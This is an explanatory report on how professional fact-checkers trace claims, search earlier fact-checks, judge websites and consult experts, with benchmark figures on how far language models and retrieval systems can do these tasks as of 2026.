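# How human fact-checkers gather evidence from people, data, graphics and recordings, and what automated systems can imitate

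## What fact-checkers count as evidence and how often they use each kind

Fact-checkers test public claims against evidence and publish their findings. Each published report, called a fact-check, sets out the evidence and gives a conclusion, called the verdict. The claim may come from a politician's speech, a newspaper article, a Facebook post or a forwarded WhatsApp message. The person or account that made it is the claimant.

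Fact-checking grew out of journalism. Some American news magazines have employed staff since the 1920s to check articles before they go to print, and publishers still do this internal checking. External fact-checkers test public statements by others. Some work for independent organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States or Africa Check, others at fact-checking desks inside newspapers and news agencies. There were 341 independent fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2021. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports 439 in 111 countries in May 2024, by which time growth had stalled. The smaller organisations employ four to six people. Many organisations have signed the standards of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a body at the Poynter Institute that bars its members from political ties.

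### From a claim to a published fact-check

Fact-checkers in very different countries describe much the same routine. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) divides it into five steps. Fact-checkers first choose a claim, either from media they monitor or from readers' requests. They put the claim in context, often by contacting the claimant. They then consult data and experts, write up the findings with a rating, and finally publish the report and try to spread it.

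A fact-checker in Kazakhstan described to Micallef and colleagues how he checked a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked the Hong Kong police the sixth most reliable in the world in 2019. He first had to find out whether the think tank existed, and whether it was a think tank at all or merely a firm registered in Canada. Then he had to find the study and check how many countries it covered and what criteria it used. All the uncertainty in the job was in finding and judging this evidence. Writing the article then took about half an hour, and editing and publishing it took another half hour.

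Other researchers divide the fact-checking process differently. Warren and colleagues use four steps: choosing claims, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict and communicating it. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) adds monitoring the media daily, finding out whether a colleague elsewhere has already checked the claim, and searching after publication for other versions of the same falsehood.

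Automated fact-checking software, which finds evidence about a claim and proposes a verdict, follows a similar outline. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes three stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, evidence retrieval finds the documents, tables or images that bear on the claim, and claim verification produces a verdict and a written justification.

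Automated systems match fact-checkers' routine least closely in the middle step, evidence retrieval. These systems look for evidence that already exists in a form software can read, whereas fact-checkers also obtain new evidence by writing to the claimant and phoning experts. Researchers have also paid retrieval less attention than its place in the routine would suggest. Some early systems judged a claim from its wording alone. Warren and colleagues cite a content analysis which found that only 31% of research articles with the stated aim of automating fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

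### Primary and secondary sources

A primary source is the original record of a fact, such as a dataset, a court document, a full recording or a first-hand statement. A secondary source is somebody else's account of it, such as a news article or a Wikipedia page. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed regarded the search for primary sources as the core of their work. To check a claim about migration, a Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities and perhaps ask for an official statement. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". The director of a Polish organisation wanted data as raw as possible, but also asked whether a dataset covered the right period and whether anyone had found fault with its method.

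Hrckova and colleagues heard the same in Central Europe. Their interviewees used news reports for background, or to show that someone had said something, and never relied on Wikipedia. Their one large exception to the rule against secondary sources was fact-checks by other organisations.

Guo and colleagues observed in 2021 that most automated approaches, by contrast, assumed a trusted source of evidence, such as Wikipedia. FEVER, published in 2018, became a standard benchmark (a fixed set of claims with reference answers on which researchers score systems). Its makers wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering some to make them false, and a system had to find the Wikipedia text that settled each one. Systems designed this way treat only what they retrieve from their source as evidence and judge claims by whether they agree with it, so they cannot discover that the source is wrong.

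Wikipedia was a practical choice because it is a single body of clean text. Warren and colleagues point out that primary sources come in several modalities, or forms (text, tables, charts, images, video, audio, a person's testimony), and are harder for software to process. Official data may also be in awkward formats or not public at all, which Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees complained about in their own work. Ordinary search engines are another obstacle because they rank pages by how well they fit a topic, and a page can fit the topic without proving anything.

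Automated systems also weighed evidence differently from fact-checkers. Fact-checkers compare sources with one another and combine what they find, while the usual software method, stance detection, labels each document separately as supporting or refuting the claim. These descriptions fit the systems that researchers built up to about 2024. They explain why fact-checkers of that period distrusted such systems, but they are a poor guide to what a language model with web access can open today.

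### Three interview studies

Much of what researchers know about evidence-gathering comes from asking fact-checkers about it, and three studies supply most of the detail.

Micallef and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited between February 2020 and June 2021, pausing for some months when the pandemic left fact-checkers no time to reply. One round of about 150 emails recruited nobody. Fifteen participants worked for independent organisations, and most of the others worked for traditional media. No new themes appeared after 16 interviews.

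Hrckova and colleagues spoke to nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations between December 2021 and February 2022, then based a survey on the problems that came up. The survey received 24 replies from 20 European countries, covering roughly 62% of the active European organisations that had signed the IFCN's standards. Respondents rated 13 activities for frequency on a scale of 1 to 6 and for difficulty on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two medians, so the maximum score of 30 marked the greatest need for help from software.

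Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024, for about an hour each. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and the other two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for one. The call for participants drew 31 genuine responses and more than 200 junk ones. Each interviewee was asked to describe a claim they had worked on recently, so the answers draw on actual cases.

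All three samples are small, and the researchers recruited largely through professional networks, so organisations with formal standards are probably overrepresented. The researchers also relied on what interviewees said they do, without observing them. A person who says that he never relies on a news article may be describing his organisation's rule rather than his own practice. All the interviews took place by the end of July 2024, so the interviewees' opinions of software may be out of date. How they find and judge evidence has presumably changed less.

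Interviews also do not show how often fact-checkers use each kind of evidence. Micallef and colleagues linked 17 of their 21 participants to the theme of consulting data and experts, but this means only that 17 people talked about it. Finding out how many of their fact-checks required it means counting published articles.

### What the published articles contain

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) made the most careful count of fact-checkers' methods for claims in text while building the benchmark *AVERITEC*. They began with 8,000 English-language fact-checking articles from 2020 and 2021, taking every claim that fact-checkers had rated true and a random selection of the rest. They removed duplicates and dead or paywalled pages. Annotators from the company Appen then extracted each article's central claim and marked the strategies the fact-checker had used.

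A second annotator broke the fact-checker's reasoning down into questions and answered each from a web page. Annotators were told to use only pages that predated the claim, to prevent temporal leakage, in which a system finds the answer in later coverage. They could not cite the fact-checking article. A third annotator, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, the claim went through another round, and if they still differed, the researchers dropped it. The resulting dataset, AVeriTeC, has 4,568 claims from 50 organisations.

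Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report matching figures for claims that combine words with a picture. Their dataset, AVerImaTeC, has 1,297 of these claims. Annotators also took these from real fact-checks and paired them with questions, answers and web evidence from before the claim. For these claims, fact-checkers rely on reverse image search, which means searching with a picture instead of words to find earlier or similar copies.

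The table gives the share of claims in which fact-checkers used each strategy. A claim can involve several strategies. The researchers divided each dataset by date into three parts, and each range runs from the lowest share among the three parts to the highest.

| Strategy | Text claims (AVeriTeC) | Image-text claims (AVerImaTeC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | 79–89% | 85–90% |
| Consulting experts or people involved | 27–30% | 17–30% |
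| Numerical comparison | 19–31% | not reported |
| Reverse image search | excluded | 50–67% |
| Image analysis | excluded | 21–24% |
| Finding the original of an image or recording | excluded | 20–26% |

Written evidence dominates both columns, but the category is broad. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' instructions give a news article as an example, so the figure mixes primary and secondary sources and cannot be used to confirm the interviewees' stated preference for primary ones. Consultation is also broad, covering both experts and people involved in the story, provided that the fact-checker contacted them directly and reported something new.

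Some of the ranges reflect the mix of claims more than any change in method. Numerical comparison falls from 31% in the earliest part of AVeriTeC to 19% in the later two, while claims about numbers fall from 34% to between 22% and 24%. In AVerImaTeC, reverse image search rises from 50% of claims in the part that ends in May 2023 to 67% in the part that runs to March 2025, and consultation drops from 30% to 17%. Fact-checkers may now rely more on search and less on consultation, or the newer part may contain more recycled photographs or articles from different organisations. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

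AVeriTeC's figures for the format of evidence need more caution. Web text makes up 68% to 76% of the evidence items, PDF files 8% to 12%, web tables 3% to 5%, images 2% to 3%, video 1% to 2% and audio less than 1%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that fact-checkers mostly read and rarely use pictures or recordings.

The way the dataset was built explains much of this. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded every claim that couldn't be checked with text alone, such as those that depended on a photograph's origin or a speaker's voice. They also dropped claims that fact-checkers had settled only by pointing to an earlier fact-check, which lowers the 7% to 8% they report for that strategy. For the remaining claims, annotators reconstructed the evidence from web pages. Suppose a fact-checker telephones an epidemiologist, who explains why a figure is misleading. The annotator isn't allowed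 to cite the fact-check that contains this explanation, so they look for a web page that makes a similar point, and the dataset records the call as web text. If no such page exists, the annotator marks the question unanswerable or leaves it out. A system that scores well on such data has matched the written substitute for the call, but the benchmark doesn't test the call itself.

Images make up only 1.6% of the annotators' answers in AVerImaTeC, although fact-checkers used reverse image search for more than half the claims. The search starts from an image but usually leads to a web page with a date and a caption, and the annotator records the page rather than the image.

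Schlichtkrull and colleagues' agreement test did not cover the strategy labels. They had a second group redo 100 claims and found good agreement on verdicts (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the second group started after the stage at which annotators assign strategies, so the test doesn't show whether two annotators would choose the same ones.

A second count gives much higher figures for several kinds of evidence. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026) collected 5,170 fact-checked claims in French and 3,555 in German, along with the articles about them. They had large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, sort the evidence in each article into six categories. Expert testimony appeared for 75% of the French claims and 79% of the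 German ones, official records for 75% and 77%, and quantitative data for 81% and 68%. Multimedia evidence appeared for 78% and 68%, and eyewitness or first-hand accounts for 37% and 27%.

The gap between roughly 30% for consultation and more than 75% for expert testimony comes mostly from different definitions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted cases in which the fact-checker contacted someone. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues counted any statement that carries weight because of the source's expertise, including one copied from a press release or an interview elsewhere. Together, the figures suggest that most fact-checks rely on an expert's words and that perhaps a third require the fact-checker to ask for them. The multimedia figure is similarly inflated because it includes screenshots of posts and charts, and fact-checkers routinely show the post they are checking.

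The models behind the French and German numbers also made mistakes. On a sample of 50 articles per language, the best of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored about 82 out of 100 for correctness, as judged by another model, GPT-4o. The averages also depend heavily on which organisations are in the sample. The French fact-checking service of the news agency AFP used multimedia evidence for 98% of its claims and *Le Monde* for 45%, and AFP supplies two-fifths of the French data. A single percentage for all fact-checkers combines organisations that mostly debunk viral pictures with ones that mostly check politicians, though the two need different skills.

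Researchers have no agreed list of kinds of evidence. *Redefining objectivity* (Cazzamatta, 2025) divides the evidence in 1,976 articles from 12 organisations in Britain, Germany, Portugal and Spain into documentation, digital forensic tools and statements. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,106 PolitiFact articles with 49,718 links to named sources, a little under four per article, and sorts the linked statements into quotes, statistics, documents and context. When two annotators with a background in fact-checking independently sorted 100 of these statements, they agreed on the type for only 58%, and context caused most of the difficulty. One statement can fit several types. For example, a minister who reads out a figure from a ministry report supplies a quote, a statistic and a document in one sentence. The percentages in this field can therefore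 separate common practices from rare ones, but differences of a few points between studies mean little.

### Three grades of automation

Each task gets one of three grades for how well software can do it, separate from how often fact-checkers do it.

A system can do a task alone if a fact-checker could use its result without anyone repeating the work. The grade covers gathering evidence, not the decision to publish. In the organisations that Hrckova and colleagues studied, at least one editor looks at every fact-check before it is published, and that would still apply if a system had found the evidence.

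A system can do a task with human checking when its results are useful but wrong too often, or too seriously, to rely on unchecked, and when checking them takes clearly less time than doing the task from scratch. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues that if a tool gave her a fact-check with sources, she would click through to each one to "make sure it says what the AI says it says", and would then use the material. The same answer without sources would save her no time.

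A person must do a task when software cannot reach the evidence, as with a witness who will talk only to a reporter she trusts, or when the only way to check the software's answer is to redo the whole job. Some judgments also need a named person who will take responsibility for them. One of Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees said, "We can be sued for everything we write."

The grades here are as of December 2026. A 2024 model's failure at a task is weak evidence about what current models can do, and a task that needed a person then may now need a person only to check the result. Access problems last longer, because a better model does not make an unpublished record public.

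## Tracing a claim and searching for earlier checks

After choosing a claim, a fact-checker first tries to find out where it came from and whether somebody has already tested it. *PolitiFact’s checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) lists seven steps: ask the claimant for evidence, look for earlier fact-checks, search the internet, search specialised databases, consult experts, use libraries and books, and finally ask what else remains.

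### Asking, searching and archiving

PolitiFact starts with the claimant because, in Holan's experience, people seldom make a claim up entirely. Its reporters contact the politician, or a press secretary, spokesperson or attorney, and ask what the statement was based on. The answer saves time and identifies the report or statistic the claimant had in mind, which reporters could only infer from a search. A viral image usually has no identifiable speaker to ask, so reporters look in the image for a citation or fine print. Political campaigns' television advertisements often name their sources in small type.

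PolitiFact uses earlier fact-checks mainly as leads to sources that the reporter can confirm independently and to experts who know the subject. Holan thinks reporters rarely find a topic that nobody has checked, and by 2022 PolitiFact alone had published more than 18,000 fact-checks. She also recommends *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, but the paper abandoned it after its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, working in 70 languages. More than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025, and only ten started.

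Reporters begin the internet search with a plain Google query to see what most people see. They then narrow the results with short commands called operators. Quotation marks find an exact phrase, "site:" restricts the search to one website, and "filetype:pdf" returns only PDF documents. A reporter looking for a ministry's original report could combine the last two. Reporters also try other search engines and vary their words. For a claim about climate change, Holan suggests "global warming", "carbon capture", "EPA regulations" and several other terms. For photographs, reporters use a reverse image search.

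Web pages also change or disappear, but fact-checkers can often read earlier versions in the Wayback Machine, a service of the Internet Archive that keeps dated copies. Images and videos on social media need a separate archive. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University in the United States, created one called MediaVault in 2023, which preserves posts that fact-checkers have examined and lets others search them. The British organisation Full Fact and its Spanish partner Maldita now run the archive, which holds material from about 900 fact-checkers and researchers, according to Full Fact's *Archiving the content we check* (2026).

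Holan's last question, "What else?", prompts reporters to think of places they haven't looked and people they haven't called. Deciding when they have enough evidence is a separate judgment.

### ClaimReview

Fact-checkers can search one another's work largely because of ClaimReview, a label that publishers add to the code of a web page. It identifies the page as a fact-check and records the claim and the rating in a form that software can read. A small group that included Kessler developed the idea in 2015. Publishers had tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks by July 2025 (Poynter, 2025). Google used the labels to highlight fact-checks in its search results and estimated in 2019 that people saw these highlights about four billion times a year.

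Google no longer shows ClaimReview labels in search results. Google (2025) announced in June that it would stop supporting ClaimReview and six other kinds of label there, saying that they were not commonly used and no longer gave users much extra value. It removed ClaimReview from its reporting tools for website owners that September. A spokesperson told the IFCN that the change was a minor cleanup and that tests showed no effect on traffic to the pages. Fact-checkers were unhappy, partly because Google had not consulted them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said that their articles now risked being "just another result" among many.

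The change affects the public more than fact-checkers, because the professional tools remain. Google's Fact Check Explorer searches only fact-checks. A user types a keyword and sees the newest matches first, each with the publisher's name and rating. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, a 2025 repost of a news report, said that Google would continue to maintain the tool. Software developers can get the same results through an API, according to Google's *Fact Check Tools API* documentation. Verified researchers can apply for Fact Check Insights, a full collection of ClaimReview data. Full Fact and Maldita have taken over both Fact Check Insights and MediaVault.

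A search of this kind finds only the fact-checks that publishers have tagged, and publishers now have less reason to tag them. Bill Adair, who directs the Reporters' Lab, urges them to continue so that chatbots and other AI products can use the tags. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) used ClaimReview tags to estimate that fact-checkers were publishing about 6% fewer articles than in 2024. If publishers stop tagging, it will be hard to tell whether a future fall in that count means fewer fact-checks or only fewer tags.

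### Lateral reading

Searching brings up unfamiliar websites, and a fact-checker has to decide quickly which ones to trust. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge such sites. Participants thought aloud as they used live websites, which they could leave at any time. The researchers scored their conclusions on three tasks.

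In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. The second task concerned minimumwage.com, which described its sponsor, the Employment Policies Institute, as a research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute. The third task was to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teacher tenure. David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had paid the costs.

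| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| College website, score out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Academy website, score out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum-wage site, score out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Time to find the site's sponsor | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who identified Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Lawsuit, score out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
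| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The fact-checkers did better because they left the site to find out who was behind it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name, and came back to the article more than a minute later, knowing what kind of group had written it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means opening new browser tabs to see what others report about a site. Most historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by its own contents. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College article's reference list, in which three of the ten references were to an online dictionary and Yahoo News blogs. Among the students, 60% thought the College was the more reliable of the two.

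Search technique also mattered. One historian investigating minimumwage.com searched for its name as separate words without quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. In the third task the fact-checkers were the slowest group because they read down the list of results before clicking and then confirmed Welch's name in a second source. Another historian spent nearly three minutes on the original court document, which never mentioned Welch. Fact-checkers value primary sources, but in this task news reports gave the answer faster. Several of the professionals also opened Wikipedia first, but they used it to find better sources, which is compatible with the rule against relying on it.

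Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that their samples were small and that time limits and observers may have changed how people behaved. Two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. All three tasks required finding out who was behind a website or lawsuit, which fact-checkers do for a living. The experiment is good evidence that lateral reading helps people judge sources, but it did not test whether fact-checkers reach more accurate verdicts on claims.

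### When nothing contradicts the claim

Knowing where a claim came from also helps fact-checkers refute it when no document contradicts it directly. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives an example from PolitiFact, the claim that "half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 ...". Reputable news organisations would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks, and a search for a contradicting document would find nothing. The fact-checkers instead looked at why people believed the claim. It assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and refuting that assumption left the claim without support.

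Glockner and colleagues distinguish this method from global counter-evidence, which rules out a claim whatever the claimant's reasons for it. For example, official statistics can contradict a claim about which income group gained most in the 1980s. Without such evidence, a fact-checker needs what they call a source guarantee, an assurance that a document is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for the claim. One false claim held that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. Nothing in the tax legislation behind it specifically contradicted this, so the text counted against the claim only because the fact-checkers knew that the claimant had relied on it.

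To see how common this is, the researchers read 100 fact-checks of false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, another American site. They set aside 25 that involved scams or required image analysis. In 49 of the other 75 (65%), the fact-checkers had relied on a source guarantee. In 35 of these cases the basis did not support the claim, and in 14 the basis was not credible (a satirical article, for example). The fact-checkers used global counter-evidence to settle 20 claims (27%). They rejected another five because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and relied entirely on expert statements for the last.

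Benchmarks of the time assumed the opposite. FEVER's claims were altered Wikipedia sentences, so Wikipedia could always contradict the false ones. A system that searches for documents resembling the claim can do well on such a test. It cannot check the shark claim, since the document it needs is about squalene, which the claim never mentions. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a system that sees only the claim's wording would have to know that the claim is false, and why, before it could recognise the relevant document.

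The counts are less certain than the argument. They come from 75 claims on two American websites, and in a pilot two of the researchers chose the same strategy for nine claims out of ten. The categories can also overlap, since a complete list of vaccine ingredients would arguably contradict the shark claim outright. But even if several claims moved to the other category, global counter-evidence would settle only a minority of the 75.

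Glockner and colleagues also surveyed 16 datasets. Six contained no real-world misinformation, and the other ten had evidence that was insufficient to justify the verdict, evidence that came from after the fact-check, or both. The use of later evidence is called temporal leakage, and the researchers studied it in MultiFC, a 2019 dataset with evidence gathered through Google. For 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims, automatic pattern matching flagged leaked evidence, mostly text from the finished fact-check or articles repeating it. The researchers checked 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found leaks in 32.

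The leaks had a large effect on scores. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the evidence snippets without the claim. It gave the right rating for 59% of claims with leaked evidence and 23% of the others. On Snopes claims the gap was smaller, 68% against 54%. Systems that score high on such a dataset do so mostly by finding somebody else's answer.

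Later benchmarks such as AVeriTeC exclude evidence newer than the claim. But a date limit on web pages cannot remove what a language model learned in training, and a recent model's training data may include the fact-check of an old claim.

### Whether language models can trace a claim

Some of Glockner and colleagues' criticism no longer applies to the newest systems. A large language model (LLM) agent, which chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as web search, can look beyond documents that resemble the claim. It can look up the claimant, find a speech and open the report that the speech cites. A direct test would give agents real claims and score them on whether they found what the claimant actually based the claim on, but the closest tests cover only parts of that task.

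Part of tracing a claim is finding the document behind a vague reference. The 2026 edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, asked teams to identify the scientific paper behind a claim on the web, in English, German or French. A system scores 1 for a claim if it lists the right paper first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on down to fifth place. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports an average score of 0.74 when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ordered the candidates, and 0.76 when a larger language model from 2026 checked the candidates against the claim. A system that listed the right paper first three times in four and left it out of the top five otherwise would average 0.75. This accuracy is useful to a person who will open the paper anyway, but too low to rely on without checking.

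Tracing a claim also involves noticing when many pages repeat a single source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on this, using invented facts so that no model could know the answer from training. In one scenario, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of a fictional town, and the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

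Each model answered questions about 100 such scenarios. GPT-4o mini presented the poorly sourced claim as established in 96% of them, GPT-4.1 in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%. The figure was 5% for OpenAI's o3, 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. These five still accepted the claim in 79% to 100% of cases when independent primary records supported it, so they were not simply refusing to commit themselves. Sonnet had the lowest rate and doubted about a fifth of the well-supported claims.

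The good results looked less secure when Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still distinguished one origin from two, but Haiku and Sonnet now accepted most of the claims that had a single source. This suggests that Haiku and Sonnet had been reacting to the original source's admission of its own weakness, which rumours on the real web seldom include.

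Agents that divide the work between models can also lose a judgment about sourcing when one model summarizes the evidence for the next. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the sourcing correctly in 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label about the sourcing to the summary reduced this to three. A system that gathers evidence for a fact-checker should therefore pass on its judgment of each source along with the text.

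Jiao and colleagues supplied all the pages, so the models did no searching. The test shows that the better models of 2026 can recognise a weak origin when given one, and newer models may do better, but it doesn't show that they would find one themselves. Developers are also trying to teach agents the search routine. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turns professional practice into written instructions for agents, including how to word searches for different kinds of claim, how to trace a statistic to its original source and how to treat earlier fact-checks. The instructions require a search for counter-evidence and include guidance for when evidence is absent, which Glockner and colleagues' counts suggest will happen often.

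When a claimant has never published a reason for a claim, searching cannot replace asking them for their evidence, which is the first item on PolitiFact's list. An agent may find a plausible basis for the claim and refute it, even though the claimant was relying on something else.

### Matching a new claim to an old fact-check

An earlier fact-check of the same claim is often the best thing a fact-checker can find, because false claims come back in new words. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls earlier fact-checks a highly effective source of evidence in practice, although researchers treat using them in benchmark experiments as "cheating". *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) places the search for earlier fact-checks before the search for new evidence, much as PolitiFact does. Claim-matching software does this by taking a new post and searching a database of claims that fact-checkers have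 already tested.

The largest recent comparison is *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a competition that drew 31 teams in its final phase. The organisers collected social media posts that fact-checkers had linked to a fact-check, through ClaimReview or warnings on Facebook and Instagram. For each post, a system had to return ten claims from a database of fact-checked claims, and it succeeded if at least one was a correct match. In one track, which covered ten languages, the post and the claim were in the same language. In the other, they could be in different languages, so a Hindi post might match an English fact-check. This second track had 4,000 test posts and more than 272,000 claims to search.

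The winning team, PINGAN AI, succeeded for 96.0% of posts in the same-language track and 85.9% in the cross-language track. It published no paper describing its system. BM25, an older keyword method, reached 81.2% and 60.3%, even when everything was translated into English.

Most teams used embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the post's list with those of all the claims and keeps the closest matches. Some teams then used a larger language model to rank the best candidates. The team TIFIN India translated everything into English, found 50 candidates with the embedding model Stella 400M and reordered them with the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scoring 93.8% and 81.0%. RACAI worked in the original languages with one multilingual embedding model, BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2-9B, and scored 93.8%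 and 82.5%, so translation gave no clear advantage.

The software does not have to be expensive. *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system that scored 92% and 80% using models with fewer than 500 million parameters, which is small by current standards. An organisation with five employees could run something similar. Matching claims across languages also helps where local fact-checks are scarce. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for this on 47 languages in 283 combinations.

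The SemEval scores depend partly on the size of the database. The winner scored 100% in Malay, with 686 claims to search, and 91.6% in English, with more than 145,000. Hindi posts matched with English claims make up 2,337 of the 5,322 correct cross-language pairs, so they heavily influence the cross-language results. The organisers also estimate that about 15% of the links in the original data depend on a picture or video that text-only software cannot process, although the high scores suggest that the accompanying words were often enough to find the match. The data also lack many valid matches, and a system that finds one of these gets no credit, so the scores understate how well the systems perform.

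The competition also didn't require systems to decide whether a claim was new, as fact-checkers must do daily, because every test post had a match somewhere in the database. Systems didn't have to choose among their ten candidates either. That choice can be difficult, because a changed date or place can turn a false claim into a true one.

### Grade

A system can search for earlier fact-checks if a person checks the results. A list of ten candidates from the system usually contains the right one, and reading ten headlines takes far less time than searching in several languages. The person then has to decide whether the old verdict fits the new wording or the claim is new.

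Tracing a claim to its source gets the same grade when the source is public. The better models of 2026 can recognise a weak source among the pages they have, and a person can open the source and confirm that the claimant relied on it. If the claimant has published no source, a person must ask the claimant, because the answer is not yet anywhere a system could search.

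## Consulting experts, officials and witnesses

Fact-checkers often need information that nobody has published. Besides contacting the claimant, they ask specialists what a technical document means, officials for figures missing from public databases, and witnesses what they saw. This takes time, and most of the fact-checkers Micallef and colleagues interviewed named dealing with outside people as one of the main barriers to checking more claims.

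### When documents are not enough

A Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that she could not verify a figure herself, so she asked environmental experts, "is this a realistic number?" People who work with such figures know roughly what range to expect, even if no document covers the particular case.

Experts also help when the documents exist but a lay reader could easily misread them. Holan calls expertise a safeguard against misinterpreting data, and thinks some scientific topics are so complex that only experts can point to a solid conclusion. A fact-checker in Central Europe told Hrckova and colleagues that coworkers very often asked specialists in finance, energy or climate to assess a politician's statement, including what it implied. Such help lets generalists check claims on almost any subject. Most of Micallef and colleagues' interviewees took whatever claim their editors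 assigned, whether or not they knew the subject.

Claims are hardest to check when nobody has measured what they describe. Buholcs (2024), in *How Latvian fact-checkers work*, interviewed eight people from five Latvian organisations about such cases. When statistics and research were missing, some turned to experts, while others used circumstantial evidence to decide which explanation was most likely. It was also common to drop the claim. When studies contradicted one another, the fact-checkers tried to follow the general scientific consensus rather than a single article. An expert can often identify that consensus much faster than a reporter can by reading the literature.

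Cazzamatta (2025) notes in *Fact‐Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* that fact-checkers cannot check a claim without public data and expert analysis. An expert's availability can therefore determine whether a fact-check appears.

### Finding and questioning an expert

PolitiFact's reporters look for experts on university websites, in the work of other reputable journalists and in earlier fact-checks. They also regularly track down and interview people who have written relevant books. Nearly all of Micallef and colleagues' interviewees cultivated relationships with doctors, scientists and professors so that they could consult them often. The one exception worked for a traditional media outlet whose policy was to vary its experts.

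Both habits have drawbacks. A known expert is more likely to answer and already understands what the reporter needs, but a fact-checker who always calls the same economist gets only that economist's view. Most interviewees also wanted local experts. During the pandemic they redid checks that foreign organisations had already published, partly because their readers might not know the experts those organisations quoted.

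A fact-checker should look into an expert's interests before relying on the answer. Lateral reading works for people as well as for websites, and the useful searches cover the expert's employer, funders, paid consulting and any campaigning on the issue. For example, an economist at the Employment Policies Institute, the group behind minimumwage.com, might give an accurate answer about the minimum wage, but readers would want to know that a lobbying firm created the institute.

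How a fact-checker words a question matters as much as whom they ask. The Ukrainian journalist asked about one number, which an environmental scientist is qualified to judge. If she had asked whether the politician was right, she would have invited the scientist to judge tone, motive and politics too, and on those a scientist's opinion is worth no more than anyone else's. A fact-checker can also use a narrow question to find out whether the expert has the relevant knowledge, because someone who doesn't will tend to answer a broader question instead.

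PolitiFact's reporters then ask the expert to name a critic, which Holan words as "Is there anyone whose opinion you respect that might disagree with you?" This leaves less of the selection to the reporter, although an expert is likely to respect opponents whose views are fairly close to her own. Fact-checkers outside the United States do something similar. For political claims, Micallef and colleagues' interviewees sought people of opposing ideologies, and a Slovenian fact-checker described finding experts with different views, seeing where they agreed and disagreed, and combining what they said. Some interviewees consulted only one expert if another organisation had already checked the claim, and linked to its report.

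Looking for disagreement can also mislead. A determined reporter can find a dissenter on most scientific questions, and quoting one professor on each side makes a settled question look open. The Latvian fact-checkers' rule of following the consensus guards against this, as does asking each expert how many colleagues share their view.

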